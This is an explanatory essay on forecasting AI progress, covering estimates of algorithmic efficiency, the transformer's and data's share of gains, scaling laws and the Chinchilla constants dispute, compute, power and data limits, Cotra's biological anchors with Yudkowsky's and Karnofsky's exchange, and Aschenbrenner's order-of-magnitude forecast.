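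Nobody has retrained a decade of language models in this way, so researchers mostly rely on statistics. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on predicting text from Wikipedia and newspapers. Most of the results came from other researchers' papers, and the rest from their own tests. They fitted a formula in which a model's error depends on its size and its training data, and in which both count for more each year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of a little under 3 each year.

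This figure is now standard, but it is shaky. Compute and methods improved at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. But the companies with the largest computers probably had better methods, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

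The next estimate came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, working with Google DeepMind. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To estimate how much extra compute alone raises capability, they used Meta's LLaMA models, because within each generation Meta trained several sizes with the same methods and data. They counted any improvement at the frontier beyond what extra compute would have produced as a gain in efficiency.

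Averaged over three LLaMA generations, the estimated efficiency gain was about 6x a year, with a possible range of 1x to 50x. The second generation gave 4x and the third gave 20x. Extra compute raised capability less in the third generation, so efficiency had to account for more of the overall progress. Ho and his co-authors could not explain the difference and trusted the third generation's result less.

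The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier one. Compute efficiency improved 16x a year on the median line and 60x on an average weighted by his own judgment. He expected about 20x over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

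Scher was measuring catch-up progress, or how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up have an advantage the leader lacked, because they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of the language model BERT with 3 percent of the training compute, but the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT. A high rate of catch-up therefore shows how fast a capability will spread, but is much weaker evidence of how fast the best models are improving. A commenter on the full version of Scher's post thought even his measure of catch-up was too high, and developers do increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

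Small samples can also give absurd results. xAI's Grok 4 came out about a month before GPT-5, which performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5 to the 12th power, or about 240 million, in a year. Anson Ho, who led both of the statistical studies, gives this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and his best guess is an improvement of around 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x.

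Several estimates of yearly efficiency gains cluster around 3x or 4x, including one from Amodei. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is a coincidence, because some of the figures measure efficiency in training a model and another measures efficiency in running one. The evidence does support the claim that efficiency has improved severalfold a year, much faster than chips have. If the rate stayed constant, whether at 3x or 10x, effective compute would still follow an ordinary exponential.

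### The transformer's share

Statistics of this kind give a total without showing which inventions produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by swapping the components of a small modern transformer one at a time for older ones and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than 2x each. A modern transformer with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly duplicated one another.

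That was puzzling because Ho and Besiroglu's trend implied a total gain of about 22,000x over roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the gap between them widened as the training runs grew. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When the researchers reversed the main changes made to transformers since 2017, the gap between the old and new versions stayed about the same at every size.

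Extending these lines to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360x since the LSTM. The switch to the transformer accounts for 352x of this, or 72 percent on a logarithmic scale. Another 3.7x comes from a correction in 2022, when developers learned that their models had been too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Everything else contributes 2.6x.

In their earlier statistical study, Ho and colleagues had estimated a much smaller gain from the transformer, about 7x, with a range of 3x to 46x. The estimates differ mostly because that study assumed an innovation gives the same gain at any scale, whereas the 352x figure applies only to very large training runs. The 352x figure is also an extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments used at most about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of frontier training runs in 2023. LSTMs might have done better if researchers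 had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on transformers. The exact figure is unreliable, but earlier work on speech supports the finding that transformers gain more from scale.

Measured efficiency can therefore rise even when nobody invents anything. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of transformer on ever larger computers. Compared with an LSTM, the transformer appears to become about 63 percent more efficient every year, because its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Its advantage over a slightly older transformer stays at about 2x, so by that comparison its efficiency doesn't grow at all. Some of the progress that the statistical studies attributed to a steady flow of new ideas may have come from applying one idea, the transformer, with increasing computing power.

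### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that people have credited algorithms with gains that came from better training data. In 2019 developers trained models on fairly raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, choose the mix of data carefully and add text that other models have written for training. He makes the same point about reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which he says works partly because ordinary training had already made models good enough to get some answers right, so the new method had something to reward.

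In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and six years of better recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

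Part of the gain from data came from drawing on more of the web and selecting pages better. The 2019 collection contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The 2025 collection draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Results also depended on the test. A collection rich in patents, legal opinions and computer code did worse than the 2019 collection, probably because the benchmarks consisted mostly of questions in everyday English.

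Together, the data and the recipes improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. That is much less than the 44x from multiplying 12 by 3.7, so here too the gains overlapped. The yearly rate is also well below the standard estimate of 3x. Patel and Han offer several reasons, including that their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. They also think filtering matters less for a very large model, which can absorb poor text without much harm. In their view, the main achievement of research on models was to make huge training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that measures of compute savings don't capture.

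### What is left of the no-new-ideas argument

Up to 2023, these results are consistent with the sceptics' claim that recent AI contains few new ideas. Most refinements to the transformer between 2017 and 2023 improved it little. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the gain in language models' performance to larger models and more data, and only 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. They also found no strong evidence that algorithmic progress had sped up drastically. It seemed faster after 2017 than before, but dividing the period at other years showed little difference.

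The premise that AI rests on one old method, backpropagation, looks much weaker if the transformer made large training runs hundreds of times more efficient. Developers who had kept to the LSTM, an earlier design, would then have got far less from the same computers. Developers trained both designs with backpropagation, so its age explains almost nothing about the difference.

If, as these results suggest, a single idea can keep producing gains for years as computers grow, AI can improve quickly without new ideas, and a slowdown would come from a lack of computing power instead. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers may not recognise the next such idea. The transformer's advantage looks modest in a small experiment, so a better design could have gone unnoticed in an old paper because nobody has tried it at scale. Even automated researchers would need large computers to test such designs.

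Their accounting stops in 2023 and leaves out the reasoning models that followed, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and a colleague at Epoch, Arden Berg, estimated that the first reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a 10x increase in training compute would have. One more large idea in the six years after the transformer displaced its main competitor is consistent with either a slow or an accelerating pace of discovery.

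### More compute, but not always for training

Growth in training compute has become harder to interpret since 2025. In February of that year, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that headlines had already declared scaling dead the previous autumn. Epoch estimates that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still did better on many benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions.

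Much of the improvement seems to have come from the later stages of training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came only from reinforcement learning and other work done after the initial training on text. OpenAI doesn't publish enough detail for outsiders to check this. If the claim is right, the company found a cheaper way to improve performance for a while, and the size of the initial training run became a poor guide to progress.

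Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, since a model has to attempt each problem many times. A finished model uses more when it writes out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. On typical benchmarks, the score rises by about the same amount each time the length of the reasoning is multiplied by a fixed factor. If ten times as much reasoning adds ten points, adding twenty points takes a hundred times as much. This reasoning uses computing power for every question a user asks, whereas the developer trains the model only once.

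GPT-5 is therefore evidence against the rule that better models need larger training runs. It is weaker evidence that AI no longer depends on computing power, because developers moved much of that power to other uses.

### An early warning that the trend could not last

People have predicted the end of this growth before. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues examined 1,058 papers and concluded that progress along existing lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, they found that the compute required rose with roughly the ninth power of performance, so doubling performance would take about 500 times as much compute. Cutting the error rate from 11.5 to 5 percent would take around 100,000 times more computation and cost about $100 billion on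 the hardware of the day. Reaching 1 percent would cost $10^20, around a million times the output of the world economy.

Some of these predictions were right. The compute used by leading systems grew about 10x a year between 2012 and 2019, and has grown closer to 4x or 5x a year since then. Training also became as expensive as feared, with a frontier model costing hundreds of millions of dollars by 2024. Progress on ImageNet was slow, and in 2022 Google researchers got the error down to about 9 percent, still far from 5 percent.

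But deep learning did not soon stall, as a reader of the paper in 2020 might have expected. Companies paid far more than seemed reasonable at the time, and growth of 4x a year for five years is still a factor of 1,000. They spent the money mostly on language models, which earned revenue, and not on the last few percentage points of an image benchmark. Thompson and colleagues had said that progress could continue if methods became dramatically more efficient, and methods did. Neil Thompson later helped to measure this improvement as a co-author of both the 2024 estimate of 3x a year and the study that traced most of the gain to the transformer.

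If a distant target would be absurdly expensive to reach with today's methods, that rules out reaching it that way. It is a mistake to also conclude that progress will end soon.

### Money, electricity, chips and text

Money is the easiest limit to calculate. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, starts from training compute that doubles every six months, or grows 4x a year. The amount of computation that chips provide for the same price doubles only about every two years, so spending has to roughly triple every year. If it tripled, a $1 billion training run in 2024 would become one of about $730 billion in 2030, and Korinek mentions trillion-dollar runs by the end of the decade. By 2034 a run would cost $59 trillion, about half of world output in 2024. Spending can't keep tripling for that long unless AI has made the economy much larger, so this driver of growth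 must weaken by the early 2030s at the latest, and probably sooner.

Electricity and chips could become limits before then. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch, estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030. Electricity was the tightest constraint, but it would still allow a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A run of this size would need a campus drawing several gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce, or a network of data centres that share the work. In 2025 Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that training a leading model could take more than 4 gigawatts by 2030.

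Sevilla and colleagues expected chip production to allow somewhat more, about 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The main difficulty was making enough of the fast memory that AI chips need and packaging it with the processors, since factories for both take years to build. Starting from GPT-4, growth of 4x a year would reach about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, slightly over the estimate for electricity. Growth of 5x a year would exceed both estimates. The study therefore supports the expectation of large increases this decade, but it leaves little room for the trend to continue into the next.

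Text may run out sooner. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch, estimated in 2024 that public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In the 2022 version of the study, they had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They moved the date later after finding that filtered web pages worked better than they had assumed and that models could be trained on the same text several times.

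However, developers can reuse the same text only so many times, and fewer times for the mixture-of-experts models that many now prefer. These models save computation by using only some of their weights for each token. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), a set of lecture slides, notes that they still need data in proportion to all their weights. It adds that, in practitioners' experience, training on the same text more than about twice harms them more than it harms ordinary models. Filtering can't solve the problem either, because it selects from a stock of text that grows slowly.

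Developers can have models write new training text, or they can buy data that doesn't exist on the web. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on expert-written examples and on simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. It is unclear from public evidence how far machine-written text can replace human text, and Patel and Han treat this as one of the most important open questions. The supply of simulated tasks has no obvious limit in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. For other jobs, developers might need to record people at work for years. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such bottlenecks would slow very rapid progress but not stop it.

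### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, even if none of these resources runs out. He argues that the recent gains came from a source of compute that was cheap only at first.

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. If it accounts for 1 percent of that cost, a company can do ten times as much and raise the total by only 9 percent. Once it accounts for half, a further tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord points out that some developers had reached roughly that share by 2025. From then on, scaling up reinforcement learning is as expensive as any other kind of scaling.

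Ord also thinks that scaling up reinforcement learning improves a model less than scaling up initial training by the same factor. Using charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model, he calculates that matching the gain from letting a model reason for 100 times as long takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Matching the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much initial training, would take roughly a million times as much reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning remains an option, but users have to pay for it every time.

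The arithmetic about shares of the budget is hard to dispute, and it explains why progress may have been unusually easy in 2024 and 2025. The million-fold figure is much less certain, because it comes from a few curves for one early model, and developers have since had strong incentives to find better methods and practice problems. Ord's argument would also be weaker if larger initial training runs began to produce worthwhile gains again. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed the problems that held these runs back, and Transformer concludes that the race to scale them up isn't over. But larger runs would still face the limits on money and electricity, so they would do more to delay a slowdown than to prevent one.

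The severity of a slowdown would depend on whether efficiency keeps improving when computing power grows more slowly. The table shows three possibilities. In the second and third rows, spending stays flat, so computing power grows only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4x a year. The third row also lowers efficiency growth to 1.57x a year, the rate Patel and Han measured in small models, as a rough stand-in for progress without larger training runs.

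| | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 5x | 3x | 15x | 760,000x |
| Spending stops growing | 1.4x | 3x | 4.2x | 1,300x |
| Spending stops growing and efficiency slows | 1.4x | 1.57x | 2.2x | 50x |

The third row is pessimistic because it leaves out reinforcement learning and any new idea on the scale of the transformer. Its assumption about spending is also harsh, since spending growth could slow without stopping. But the row shows the importance of the finding that efficiency depends on scale. Under the row's assumptions, five years of progress would add about as much effective compute as the recent trend adds in 17 months.

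## Forecasts built on training compute

A forecaster who knows whether effective compute grows 2x or 15x a year still has to work out what AI will be able to do with it. Researchers have a good formula for how a language model's errors in predicting text decrease as compute grows. They have no comparably good formula for the abilities that would make AI transformative, so the most influential forecast of the early 2020s relied on comparisons to biology.

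### Scaling laws

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, and zero if it always gave that token a probability of one.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the training compute. Each relationship was a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Doubling the number of weights multiplied the loss by about 0.95 when text and compute were plentiful. Ten times as much compute lowered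 the loss by about 11 percent, and on the same trend, halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much compute.

These returns diminish steeply but predictably, so a developer can use small training runs to estimate what a large one will achieve. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends flattening, though they noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

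They also advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times larger but the training text only 1.8 times longer. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same tenfold increase. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers normally lower during training. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule regardless of the amount of text, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

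Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested their advice on a full-sized model. The company had already trained Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens of text. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues counted this 2022 correction among the gains in efficiency.

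Their formula for the loss L is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

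For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. N to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. D to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, which makes the third term 0.163. The total is 1.94. Compute is roughly six times N times D, so ten times the compute allows both N and D to grow by a factor of the square root of ten.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
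|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from too few weights | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Loss from too little text | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.086 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.81 |

At a loss of 1.94, the model gives the right token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 14.4 percent. At a loss of 1.86, the probability is 15.5 percent, so a tenfold increase in compute raises it by about one percentage point.

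### From lower error to new abilities

A difference of one percentage point can matter, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and an important ability can affect only a tiny part of it. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 1 percent to 90 percent, it has learned arithmetic, yet its average loss falls by only 0.0045. Someone watching the loss would not notice, and someone who predicted it perfectly would not know whether the improvement came from arithmetic or from better guesses about punctuation.

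The average can hide weaknesses on particular kinds of text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' results, Chinchilla predicted most kinds of text better than Jurassic-1, a larger model from another company, but was worse at predicting a collection of mathematics problems.

Tasks with many steps further complicate forecasts, because steady improvement on each step can look like the sudden arrival of an ability. If a job needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the job 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step, 82 percent. The scaling law doesn't give the success rate per step for any particular job. It also covers only the initial training on text, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning and long reasoning behind much of the progress since 2024.

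### The dispute over the constants

The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce them without the original data. They recovered 245 training runs from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, reading each model's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla and their two other methods supported that ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues also reported a margin of error so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify, and they had probably done fewer than 500.

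Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. Rounding the exponent for text from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the third term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped before it found the best constants, because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this second mistake. The refitted constants imply about 20 tokens per weight after all, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concluded that the practical advice holds up.

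The correction matters more for long-range forecasts. The refit raises the unavoidable loss from 1.69 to 1.82, give or take about 0.03. In the worked example, ten times the compute now lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.92. With a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.81, slightly below the refit's minimum for any model. Two formulas that lead to similar advice about today's models can thus differ on whether a future one is possible. Researchers still widely use the same fitting procedure, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the procedure's starting values come entirely from rules of thumb.

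### Cotra's biological anchors

Even with a perfect scaling law, we would not know how low the loss must go before AI transforms the world. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, using biology as a guide, and when somebody would be able to afford it. In her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

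Cotra began with the human brain. It has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had used 10^15 as his central estimate. Cotra assumed that an artificial network would be less efficient and would need about 10^16.

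Running a brain-sized network takes much less computation than training one. Cotra supposed that it would have about 3 × 10^14 weights and would need around 10^13 training examples, a number she extrapolated from how the data requirements of existing networks grow with size. The computation per example depends on how long the network has to act before the training program can score its performance. If one second is enough, training takes 10^16 FLOP per second × 10^13 examples × 1 second per example = 10^29 FLOP. If each example takes a day, the total is about 10^34 FLOP, and if it takes a year, about 3 × 10^36.

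She was unsure which comparison was right, so she used six, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. The table shows the approximate compute for each anchor. The ranges for the three middle anchors come from the multiplication above.

| Anchor | What training resembles | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to about age 30 | 10^24 | 5% |
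| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^29 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 10^32 to 10^35 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 10^35 to 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | What all our ancestors' nervous systems computed | 10^41 | 10% |

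The weights add up to 90 percent. Cotra assigned the other 10 percent to the possibility that every anchor is far too low, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report.

For the evolution anchor, she estimated that all the relevant animals alive at any one time together performed about 10^25 FLOP per second. She multiplied this by the roughly 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared, which gives about 10^41 FLOP. Most of those animals were tiny worms, and the rest add little to the total. Later accounts sometimes give a higher figure, such as 10^45.

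Cotra next projected how much compute a developer could buy. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1 percent of US output. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. For each year, the probability of transformative AI was the weighted share of her estimates that fell within a developer's budget.

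Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. These are actually the probabilities that the computing power to train it will be affordable. Cotra thought they were probably too high for the near future, when a lack of data or testing could delay a project, and too low for the distant future, when somebody might have found a different route.

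In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, partly because AI might only need to be good at speeding up AI research, a narrower ability than she first had in mind.

### Why growth matters more than the target

Anyone can repeat the core of Cotra's calculation with newer numbers. The largest training runs that outsiders could estimate in 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 10^30 FLOP requires 2,000 times as much compute, which at 15x growth a year takes ln(2,000)/ln(15) = 7.60/2.71, or about 2.8 years. Reaching 10^35 requires 200 million times as much, which takes about seven years at the same pace. Raising the target 100,000-fold therefore delays the date by little more than four years.

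The next table repeats this for the slower growth rates that would follow if spending stopped rising, with and without a slowdown in algorithms.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to 10^30 | Years to 10^35 | Years to 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15x a year | 2.8 | 7.1 | 12 |
| 4.2x a year | 5.3 | 13 | 23 |
| 2.2x a year | 9.6 | 24 | 42 |
| No growth | never | never | never |

If effective compute grows 15x a year, it takes only 12 years to reach the amount needed to repeat the computation of all of evolution. At 2.2x a year, it takes 24 years to reach even the much lower target of 10^35. The timing of a slowdown matters too. If growth is 15x a year for three years and 2.2x afterwards, effective compute passes 10^30 as early as it would have without the slowdown, but takes about 17 years in total to reach 10^35.

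If training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, the choice between 10^15 and 10^17 operations a second as an estimate for the brain changes the forecast by only a year or two. If shortages of money, chips or electricity interrupt that growth, the estimate matters much more, because each factor of ten then takes several years. A forecast of AGI within a few years that relies on this calculation therefore depends mostly on growth continuing.

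Cotra stated her targets in terms of 2020 algorithms, and developers have since learned to get the same results with less compute. If efficiency improved 3x a year for five years, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 counts as 243 times as much compute by her measure, and every date in the top row moves about two years closer. The lowest target, 10^30 FLOP, is then less than a year away, which is a reason to doubt that it is enough as well as a reason to expect transformative AI soon.

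### Yudkowsky's objection

The main criticism of the report was that these biological quantities have nothing to do with how people will build AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky compared Cotra's method with that of the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec had estimated that the brain does 10^13 operations a second, and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, when he expected human-level AI. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

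Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to forecast AGI by comparing the computation available to computers with the brain's. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, but that people know too little about either to notice.

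Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AGI requires given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they can hardly measure researchers' knowledge and know almost nothing about how much computing power AGI requires. Cotra did include algorithmic progress, as a steady halving of the computing power required, but Yudkowsky doubted that this could represent the effect of new ideas. If her rate were right, he said, researchers using only pre-2017 methods should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computing power.

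Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on this. The LSTM's disadvantage was well above a factor of two, even against transformers that lacked the refinements researchers made after GPT-2.

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasts always place strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median forecast of about 2050, published in 2020, fit the rule.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the estimate. Cotra argued that once a brute-force route is affordable, somebody will probably take it or a cheaper one, so her calculation gives a soft upper limit on the date. Karnofsky (2021) had already made this case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

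He was also unimpressed by Platt's law. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and arrived at 15 or less. He thought Moravec's forecast looked good, considering how far ahead it was and that most people in 1988 expected nothing similar. In a later forum discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant recalled that Open Philanthropy's other reports had pointed to quite different dates, which also counts against the idea that the foundation was just repeating the customary thirty-year estimate.

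Karnofsky's reply answers the charge that Cotra ignored routes that need less compute, but the limit holds only if the route that needs more compute would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He suspected that a model with GPT's architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the day, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Nobody has run that experiment. Developers did get well beyond GPT-4, but they changed the training as well as the scale, so their results give some support to both men.

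The evolution anchor has a similar weakness when used as an upper limit. It includes the computation in animals' nervous systems but leaves out the environment they lived in, which a programmer repeating evolution would also have to simulate.

Yudkowsky had his imaginary opponents point out that if the anchors carry no information about AGI, he can't also use them to conclude that Cotra's date is too late. He conceded that this was partly fair and separated the two claims, saying that the method was uninformative and that he expected AGI sooner for other reasons.

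### What the report got right and wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checked most of Cotra's inputs against the evidence available by then, relying on a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Cotra had correctly predicted that progress would be fairly smooth and come largely from computing power. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were also close, at a time when few people foresaw data centres on today's scale.

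Cotra's large mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. She projected that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year, including only 1.3x from algorithms. On Epoch's figures, it actually grew 10.7x a year, with algorithmic efficiency improving about 3x a year. This is lower than 15x because it uses a slower estimate of growth in physical compute. Going from the roughly 10^23 FLOP OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 to 10^34 would take about 20 years at the first rate and 11 at the second. Cotra's median came later than 2040 partly because she expected spending and hardware progress to slow down.

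Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of the compute needed to match AlexNet. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not aim at that goal as directly as at a benchmark. Alexander thinks the study misled her because matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, with few large savings left to find. Cotra had told readers that she had "spent the least time" on this part of the model.

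Two critics had seen the risk. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, though elaborate, depended on one or two assumptions. He meant mainly the forecast of cheaper chips, but he also singled out the algorithm forecast as weak. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also objected that she used single values for important rates instead of ranges, which would have given more probability to very early dates.

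When Crox put Epoch's figures into an updated version of the model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI. Alexander takes this as a success for the method, since correcting one or two inputs in a forecast from 2020 gives roughly what forecasters now believe. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but so far the model has only matched current opinion, which relies partly on the same trends. Testing the method properly requires seeing whether transformative AI arrives at about the compute the anchors imply.

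The correction is also uncertain, because efficiency gains seem to depend partly on growth in computing power. If so, a forecaster who assumes gains of 3x a year will continue through a slowdown in that growth would overestimate them, whereas Cotra underestimated them.

### Aschenbrenner counts factors of ten

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a simpler forecast from the same trends. OpenAI had fired him in April 2024, he says for sharing a safety document with outside experts. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he then launched an AGI investment fund together with a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. He stood to gain if investors believed him, which is a reason to check his figures but doesn't make them wrong.

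Leopold Aschenbrenner's method drops the anchors and counts orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. According to the abstract of a talk he gave, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2x, a year, and algorithmic efficiency grows at the same rate. Together they multiply effective compute by about ten every year, close to the growth that Crox later reported. He also added gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can work with other software.

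In Aschenbrenner's view, the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Four more years at the same pace would bring another 10,000-fold increase in effective compute by 2027. He expected this to produce another jump of the same size, to models as capable as PhDs or other experts, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

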